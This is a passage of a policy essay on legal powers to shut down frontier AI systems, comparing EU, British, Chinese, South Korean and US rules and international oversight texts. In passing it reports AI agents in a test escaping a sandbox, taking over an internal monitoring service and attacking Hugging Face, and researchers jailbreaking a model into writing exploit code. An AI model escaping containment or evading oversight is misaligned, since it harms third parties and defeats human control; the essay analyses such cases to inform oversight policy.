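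The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, when they returned to Sacramento, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". They still have to decide which companies the law would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, while Anadolu Agency's account mentions only major developers of advanced models.

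### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Other governments regulate different companies and intervene in different ways. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with foreign rules, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that these disagreements have often delayed legislation.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

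Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, the same as 105 days of the highest daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

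The Commission usually begins by demanding documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A systemic risk is one that the most capable models could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these models. An independent scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert.

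The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer that expects to lose therefore has a reason to propose a remedy before the Commission imposes a harsher one.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand steps against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Withdrawal is the most drastic measure, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", which is the least specific condition. However, EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately.

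The authorities could use this power quickly in an emergency, though it was not designed as an emergency stop. Under the EU's general product rules, which the AI Act applies here, a company normally gets at least ten working days to be heard before the authorities act. If the matter is urgent, the authorities can act first and hear the company afterwards.

The Commission's power also concerns a model's availability on the EU market more than its operation. A developer that withdrew a model in the EU could keep offering it elsewhere, and the withdrawal would not obviously end its use inside the company. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not expressly require developers to maintain a shutdown capability either, although Article 14 separately requires a means of stopping certain high-risk systems. The power is therefore much better suited to withdrawing a product that has become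 too dangerous to sell than to stopping an agent during an attack.

### British, Chinese and South Korean law

The British government could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general law for disasters, in an AI emergency. The Act covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to communications or to supplies of money or energy. Ministers can then make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities, so they could plausibly ban a data centre in Britain from running a particular model.

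The regulations must be urgently necessary and proportionate to the emergency. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of ministers presenting them. The Act gives ministers great freedom in a disaster but little help beforehand, because it does not require an AI developer to be ready to carry out such an order. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Anthropic describes that work as cooperation.

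China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Officials can also direct technical measures against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking it inside China. But the measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. They would probably not cover a Chinese counterpart to the model behind the Hugging Face attack while it was used only internally, although other laws on cybersecurity and national security might still apply.

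South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of compute must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be able to respond to safety incidents. If an investigation finds a violation, the science minister can order the company to stop or correct it. As enacted, the law sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring such an order, which is far too little to influence a large developer on its own. The minister also could not use this power against a dangerous model if its developer had obeyed every rule, because the order requires a violation.

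### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government could already stop an AI model through export controls. It used them against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after the models' release.

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export". The June order therefore also covered foreign nationals in the country, as Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

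Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's later announcement gives the clearest official account of how the order worked. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models no longer required a licence. The June 12 letter had therefore required the department's permission for each of these. He based the change on a new assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that controlled technology would reach people who should not have it.

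The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It also argued that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

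Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had given its users a capability that other models lacked. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The company had an obvious interest in these findings, but the government's public statements contain much less evidence for its side. Based on the public evidence, the danger seems too small to justify a worldwide withdrawal, though officials may have known more than they disclosed.

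The two sides negotiated for most of the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. When Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5 on June 26, he cited "significant progress" in a letter that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) quoted. He lifted the controls four days later and then wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports in Fortune.

People abroad had to wait for a decision by a government they had not elected. Foreign companies that used Fable 5 lost access to it within hours, and foreign organisations could not join the first group to regain Mythos 5. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its international partners.

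The settlement also changed how Anthropic deals with the government. The broadcaster DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company made commitments that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic's published commitments include giving officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, letting officials test the safeguards, and quickly reporting serious ways to bypass those safeguards. Noqta, a Tunisian site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. That detail needs better confirmation, but such an informal threat could influence a developer long after its model was back online.

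Anthropic accepts some government powers to block a model, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order met few of those standards. The Frontier Act and California's proposal would both set out grounds for an order, a way to challenge it in court and a rule for ending it. Without such a law, a company has to negotiate with the department that blocked its model to have the block lifted.

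Export controls are also an unreliable way to shut a system down. They restrict who may receive a technology, and the June order stopped two models completely only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A developer with reliable identity checks could have kept serving Americans, so export orders will become less effective as shutdowns as these checks improve. Such an order would have done even less against the July attack, because it could have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the models, but its American employees could have left the agents running.

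## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and when

Most people in the American debate accept that AI developers should be able to shut down their own systems. They disagree about whether anyone else should be able to force a developer to do so, and how much evidence that should require. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited a poll in a press release in which 86% of voters wanted a law to guarantee a shutdown capability. As described in the release, the poll covered the capability but not whether the government should be able to order its use, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

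### The case for a government power

A company that stops a model loses sales immediately and may permanently lose customers to its rivals, but it loses nothing by leaving the model running if the alarm proves false. Supporters of a government shutdown power can cite June 2026 as an example of a company resisting. An official said the Trump administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes a harsher account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

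This example is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic considered the flaw minor and its later tests support that view. A company may refuse to withdraw a model whether or not the model is safe, so the refusal is little evidence of its motives. OpenAI left a dangerous test running in June and July, but its staff seem to have misunderstood the danger rather than weighed it against profit. The argument from delay therefore rests more on companies' incentives than on their record.

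Companies also have commercial reasons to keep control of their systems. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which backs Lieu's bill, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. That is a good reason to build a shutdown mechanism, but a company may still be slow to use it.

Another argument for letting officials order a shutdown is that they can act for people who cannot protect themselves. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, and the victims of a worse attack would have none either. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) compares a shutdown order to the recalls that US agencies order for contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars.

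Critics reply that software differs from spoiled food. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every AI model has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government may switch off a model each time somebody finds one. A shutdown can also harm people outside the company. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order hurt the cyber defenders who were using Anthropic's models. This harm doesn't defeat Lieu's argument, but an official has to count the people who lose protection as well as those who gain it.

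Making companies pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to shut down a dangerous system in time, without any new emergency power. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability is least effective at deterring the largest disasters.

Lieu's most persuasive argument is about procedure. He complains that in June officials had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and writes that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The details support him. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic only 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order.

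The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds it plausible, but he doubts that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which the existing rules traditionally did not cover. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also expresses doubt. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on June 23 (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). If the courts agree with Legion, the government could lose the only power it has used to take a frontier model offline.

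A new law would not necessarily end the improvisation, however. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a section to the Homeland Security Act but leave export law as it is, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still send a letter like the one in June. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new power exclusive, as the Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft bill both try to do.

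### The case for leaving the decision with companies

According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave the kill switch with companies. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said.

This arrangement makes sense because developers can act faster than officials and know more about their own systems. A developer can read its own logs and stop an agent in minutes, whereas an official first has to learn that something is wrong, usually from the developer. The government also has few people able to judge technical claims. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

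But being able to act quickly helps only if someone decides to act. OpenAI could have stopped its agents within minutes of the June alert but chose to continue the test. A company might be even less willing to stop in Kennedy's own worst case. A News reports that he fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until people lose control. A company at that stage might believe it was about to overtake all its competitors, which would give it a stronger commercial reason to continue than ever before.

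A government power can also leave the company free to act first, as California's proposal would. Kennedy makes a good argument for letting companies act first, but it doesn't show that only companies should be able to act.

The shortage of expertise is a more serious problem, because an official who cannot assess a warning will either ignore it or believe whoever delivered it. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create an independent agency that would review frontier models before release. If someone later reported a dangerous flaw, the agency could check the report within 72 hours against what it already knew about the model. Such a check seems feasible for a specific claim, such as a method for bypassing a safeguard, but it would be much harder for a swarm of agents whose behaviour nobody had seen before.

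### Scope, triggers and the false baseline

A size threshold would answer only part of Senator Rand Paul's objection that a mandate could reach medical software. A clinic would not have to build its own shutdown switch, but if its prescription software runs on a frontier model, the software would stop when the model does. Even after legislators decide which companies to regulate, each shutdown order must therefore specify which uses should continue.

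*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it is "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bills do name an official and describe triggers, but the triggers leave a great deal to judgment. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that it is easy to authorise an emergency shutdown but harder to establish what evidence should prompt one and whether anybody has tested the procedure.

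Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to the mandate itself. He told Reason that a legal minimum can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing to be safer. The magazine itself cites commercial drones as an example, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork held back the US industry while China took the lead.

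The drone comparison doesn't fit the AI Kill Switch Act well, because the bill would not make developers seek approval before releasing a model. Lieu also says it would not dictate how they build one, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The comparison fits Rasser's proposal for a 30-day review before release much better. The worry about a false baseline is reasonable in either case. A company could install a switch, document it and never find out whether it works. Unannounced drills would reduce this risk, since a developer cannot pass them with paperwork alone.

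### Political abuse, due process and free speech

Thierer also expects that officials would be more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to use it to stop a cyberattack. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration shows why a company might worry about misuse. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government could use its models. Rasser recounts that a senior Pentagon official called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". The company sued, alleging that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its speech and denied it due process (Batt, 2026, *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*).

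Three months later the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's two best models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, since Commerce rather than Defense gave the order, and it had received a technical warning from Amazon. But Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and Amazon's chief executive had passed the findings privately to the Treasury Secretary. Because the government published neither the order nor its evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

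A shutdown statute would be an improvement only if the power it creates is narrower than officials' existing powers. Supporters argue that written limits would help because officials can already abuse the powers they have. But the AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control so broadly that a hostile official could probably find a covered incident at any large developer.

Officials can also show favouritism by failing to act. An official might ignore a dangerous system because its owner is a political ally, and a court would then have no order to review. In June, shortly before he received the export letter, Amodei asked for a government power to block unsafe models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Most proposed protections deal only with arbitrary orders.

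Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property, does not always require a hearing in advance. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* that officials could seize and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Similar reasoning might make an emergency shutdown lawful. The comparison weakens the longer an order lasts, since officials can arrange a hearing once the immediate danger has passed. A company also needs to know what it is accused of, which was one of Anthropic's complaints in June.

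The free-speech objection was also raised against a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". Reason reports that supporters abandoned the proposal partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Shutting down one AI system would affect much less than shutting down the internet, but hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5, some of them presumably to write, research and publish.

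Orders based on a system's conduct are easier to defend than orders based on its words. The government can act against an agent that breaks into a bank, whatever opinions the agent or its owner has expressed, but it should have no power to act against a chatbot for criticising a senator. Dangerous information is harder to classify, because instructions for making a pathogen are text too. The June order also concerned text, since officials feared what the model would write for hackers. A law could limit the risk of censorship by listing the few kinds of dangerous output that justify an order and excluding political opinion.

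### How likely must the danger be?

A shutdown is worth its cost *C* if *pL* > *C*, where *L* is the loss it would prevent and *p* is the probability of that loss. The probability must therefore be greater than *C*/*L*. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

If a shutdown costs $1 billion and would avert a $100 billion loss, it is worth the cost when the probability of that loss is above 1%. For a $5 billion loss, the probability has to be above 20%.

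Officials need to know how far to trust a warning. Suppose only one alert in 1,000 is real, and a test catches 99% of real emergencies but wrongly flags 1% of false alerts. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 are real, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 false ones, so about 9% of the 1,098 flagged alerts are real.

| Loss that a $1 billion shutdown would avert | Probability needed | Should officials act on a flagged alert (9%)? |
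|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | Yes |
| $11 billion | About 9% | The costs and benefits are about equal |
| $5 billion | 20% | No |

When $100 billion is at stake, officials should order a shutdown every time the test raises an alert, even though about ten in eleven of those orders will be false alarms. Eleven shutdowns cost $11 billion and prevent, on average, one $100 billion loss, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't prove that officials are misusing the power. If only $5 billion were at stake, the same policy would cost $11 billion for every $5 billion loss it prevented.

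A company and a government can also disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose the $100 billion loss would bankrupt the company, so that it would lose only $5 billion and other people would bear the rest. If the company pays the full $1 billion for a shutdown, its threshold is 20%, while society's is 1%. At a probability of 9%, the company does best to keep the system running, but everyone else is better off if it stops. This is the clearest reason to give someone outside the company a say.

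The result depends heavily on how many alerts are real. If the figure is one in 10,000, a flagged alert is real slightly less than 1% of the time, and a shutdown is no longer worth its cost even when it would avert a $100 billion loss. If the figure is one in 100, a flagged alert is real half the time, and a shutdown is worth its cost in both examples. Frontier AI has had too few serious incidents for anyone to estimate the true figure, so legislators would be unwise to write a numerical probability into law. They could instead require officials to record their estimates and reasons for a court or later inquiry to examine.

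The model also assumes that a shutdown prevents the whole loss, but an order that arrives after agents have spread to other computers might prevent very little. It measures everything in money, although some losses are deaths. It treats a disaster from which a society could never recover as a larger version of an ordinary one, although many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. The model also leaves out some reasons to order fewer shutdowns. Repeated false alarms could make people slower to believe the next warning, and developers might hide alerts if reporting them led to expensive orders.

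These considerations affect what should trigger a shutdown. Waiting for deaths or damage produces few false alarms, but by then much of the loss has already happened. Acting on a prediction of imminent catastrophe allows an earlier response, but experts may dispute the evidence. A third option is to act on misconduct that tends to come before serious harm, such as agents escaping a sandbox or taking control of a monitoring system. Investigators can verify such misconduct, and it may come early enough for a shutdown to help. For example, OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of an internal service six days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. Some of these events will turn out to be harmless, so this trigger suits a short pause better than a long shutdown.

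### What each safeguard would do

Graded measures make it practical to intervene early, because the first steps are less disruptive than a full shutdown. Rasser's scale starts with a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow flaw, moves up to restricted access, and ends with an emergency order for an acute threat. Graded measures also help with Paul's problem of scope, since an official could halt web access for agents and leave medical software running. They do little against political abuse, because an official with a grudge could repeatedly order small restrictions that each seem proportionate.

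In the hypothetical example, a short first pause would save money. Suppose the $1 billion shutdown lasts ten days and costs $100 million a day. Instead of ordering all ten days at once, officials order a one-day pause for each alert and run a second test, which is as accurate as the first and has unrelated errors. Eleven pauses cost $1.1 billion. The second test will flag about one of the eleven again, and extending that shutdown by nine days costs about $1 billion. The total is about $2.1 billion for each real emergency, so the power is worth using even when the loss at stake is $5 billion. In practice, two tests of one model are likely to make some of the same errors, which would reduce the benefit.

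An expiry date can end a mistaken order even when the official who issued it is slow to admit the mistake. Under Rasser's proposal, an order would lapse if the government missed its deadlines, so the company would not have to bargain for its model's return. But the agency in his proposal would have 30 days to produce a full written finding, which is longer than Anthropic's models were unavailable in June. An order that expires after a month may end too late for a small company like Legion, which told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

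Rapid court review is therefore the most important protection against political abuse and unfair procedure. It also gives officials a reason to collect evidence before they act. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic's draft bill would go further and have a judge decide from the start. This would protect developers best, but it could be too slow, because a judge might need days to understand the evidence and the compromise of Hugging Face lasted only three days.

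A workable compromise would let an official order a pause of up to 72 hours. Anything longer would require a judge's approval, after a hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Secret evidence would still be a problem because judges often defer to officials on national security. The court would need technical advisers who work for neither side, and Congress would have to bar officials from issuing consecutive 72-hour orders on the same evidence.

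Reports to legislators are slower, but they can expose patterns that no single court case would show. A committee could see, for example, that officials had acted against one company five times and never against its main rival. To expose such patterns, the reports must also list serious warnings that officials decided not to act on. None of the other safeguards addresses favouritism through inaction. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report only after an order. It would also exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so journalists could not easily uncover the unreported warnings.

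Compensation would spread the cost of false alarms. If the public benefits from eleven shutdowns, even though ten prove unnecessary, it seems unfair for the affected companies and their customers to bear the whole cost. Companies that expected compensation might also report problems sooner. The AI Kill Switch Act does not provide for compensation.

But if the government paid for every false alarm, officials might hesitate to give a justified order because of the bill, and a careless developer could receive public money for an alarm that its own poor security had caused. Congress could limit payment to developers that had met their safety duties and reported the problem promptly. Customers such as Legion have a stronger claim because they cannot influence how a developer runs its systems, but there may be millions of them. A fixed payment for small businesses that lose an essential service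 would be easier to administer than calculating each customer's losses.

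## Human oversight in existing international rules

States have agreed in several texts that people should oversee AI systems, but no treaty lets one government order the shutdown of an AI system in another country. The main civilian texts range from an EU law enforceable by fines to promises that nobody can enforce.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Whom it binds | Main exemptions | Enforcement |
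|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | Companies that supply such systems in the EU | Military and national security uses, most research before release | National authorities, with fines |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Adequate transparency and oversight requirements | States that ratify it | National security, defence, most research before release | Reports to a conference of member states |
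| OECD AI Principles | Human oversight, and means to override or retire a harmful system | Nobody | National security, in part | Peer pressure |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Promotion of human oversight | Nobody | Military uses | None |
| Seoul commitments | Risk limits beyond which a company will not develop or deploy a model | Nobody, though 20 companies signed | Each company sets its own limits | Publicity |

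### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the most detailed duty of human oversight that any group of states has adopted. It applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control or running critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices also counts as high-risk.

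The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
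- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The stop function is harder to build than it sounds because it must leave the system in a "safe state". A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but software that controls a water plant's valves must first hand control to a person or another program. Otherwise, stopping it may cause the accident the button is meant to prevent.

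The list deals well with two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, causal power and epistemic access. Its item on automation bias partly addresses a third, self-control, though knowing about a bias does not remove it. The list omits the fourth, fitting intentions. Article 26 helps a little by requiring the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But an employer can still give the job to somebody whose bonus depends on keeping the system running.

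The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of security camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this check is a gate, while most of Article 14 describes a switch. EU or national law can waive the double check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

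National authorities will enforce the duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Most providers were due to comply from August 2, 2026, but a week before that date an amending law postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay has limited effect on frontier models, because Article 14 was poorly suited to them anyway. An agent taking a hacking test is not performing one of the listed uses. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. So even if Article 14 had already applied in July, OpenAI could have left its agents running without breaching it.

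A frontier model can become part of a high-risk system when, for example, a company uses it to rank job applicants. The stop function is then part of the ranking software, so a personnel manager who uses it stops only that company's software, and the model remains available to everyone else. To restrict the model itself, the EU would have to use the Commission's separate power over general-purpose models.

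### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the drafting, but China did not.

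Article 8 requires each member state to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that suit the context and the risk. This is a looser concept of oversight than the EU Act's. The convention's explanatory report lists audits, certification schemes, codes of practice and supervisory bodies as forms of oversight. A government could therefore comply by creating an agency that reviews AI systems once a year, without giving anyone the means to interrupt them. Article 16 comes closer to a shutdown power. It requires states to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but not to impose either.

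The convention applies fully to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including frontier model developers in most of their business, a state can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures", so two states that ratify it could place very different duties on the same developer.

States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an escape like the one in July, since agents that break into another company's servers can reach private data.

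Enforcement depends mostly on the states. Each must set up an independent domestic mechanism to oversee compliance and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can discuss a weak report and make recommendations but cannot impose fines.

A signature does not bind a state to these duties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. The European Parliament backed EU membership in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua noted that member states' governments still had to give final approval in the EU Council. North Macedonia also signed in 2026, and the local news site Meta.mk reported that officials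 would next compare the text with national law. It is unclear whether the convention had reached five ratifications by December 2026. Even if it had, it would place few duties on the companies that build frontier models, because its best-known signatories have not yet ratified it.

### OECD, UN and Seoul

The non-binding texts are in some ways closer to a shutdown rule. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The revised version asks for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This applies to any AI system, whatever its use, even if no harm has occurred. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on the OECD's in 2019, but the passage about decommissioning came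 later, so China did not accept it through that endorsement.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024. It encourages states to promote human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions or the option of having a human decide instead. These measures would help someone refused a loan by a computer, but would do little to help an engineer watching 1,200 agents. In September 2024, UN members also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad statement on technology that commits them "to ensure human oversight of technology". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and neither text specifies what a government must do to comply.

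At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The promise covers development as well as deployment, so on paper it applies to models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the July attack. The EU Act leaves out such models.

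Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, which weakens these promises. A company could keep its promise by setting a threshold that its models will never reach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, notes that the thresholds still lack standardised evaluation and outside verification.

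The Panel's broader criticism, which applies to all five texts, is that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about intervention, reversibility and accountability. It also warns that placing a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the result. In its view, people should concentrate on tasks that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgment, and on work that no machine can check.

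Article 14 of the EU AI Act names the right abilities for human overseers but sets no figure for any of them. A measurable rule might state within how many seconds a person must be able to halt an agent, which of the agent's actions must be reversible, and who is responsible for those that aren't. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and lawmakers gave their slow progress as a reason for delaying the article's application.

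### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed human control longest in the military field, which most of the civilian rules leave out. The talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Many armed drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot still chooses the target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That person can set the weapon in motion but may have very little ability to know what it does afterwards.

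Autonomous weapons are already subject to the laws of war. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can make these judgments in advance for a target that a machine will choose later. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can be read as allowing a commander to exercise that judgment when launching the weapon. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

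By 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on elements for possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference, which met in Geneva from November 16, would begin formal negotiations with a one-year deadline (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

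In the early hours of November 21, the conference instead gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument and recommend what legal status it should have. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them.

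Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), pointed out that only a month earlier 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiating an instrument. Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than another round of discussion. Still, if the experts use all their time, states will have talked for 14 years before they decide whether the result should bind them.

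The main obstacle is both political and procedural, because the convention works by consensus and a few states can block what 163 want. Groups of states frustrated by the same forum have bypassed it before, concluding separate treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, but both treaties still did some good because many other countries had used or stocked those weapons. A separate treaty would work much less well for frontier AI. According to the Panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out about 90% of that computing power.

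The weapons talks also suggest that a perfect definition of human control is less necessary than negotiators often assume. The experts agreed on elements of an instrument while states still disagreed about what human control means in every case. States could not agree on whether to be bound by such an instrument.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and they reached it far faster than anyone has reached agreement on autonomous weapons.

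The statement was easy to agree on for several reasons. Neither government wanted to let a computer make this decision, so neither had to give anything up. The decision is rare, and very few people have the authority to make it. The statement also didn't require any inspections or reports that could have exposed military secrets.

Those features also limit its value as a model. The statement does not define human control, and it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind that decision. Suppose an AI system interprets radar data and tells a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. Because the president still decides whether to launch, both governments could claim to have kept the commitment. But if the president cannot check the warning in that time, they have the authority to refuse a launch without enough evidence to judge whether they should.

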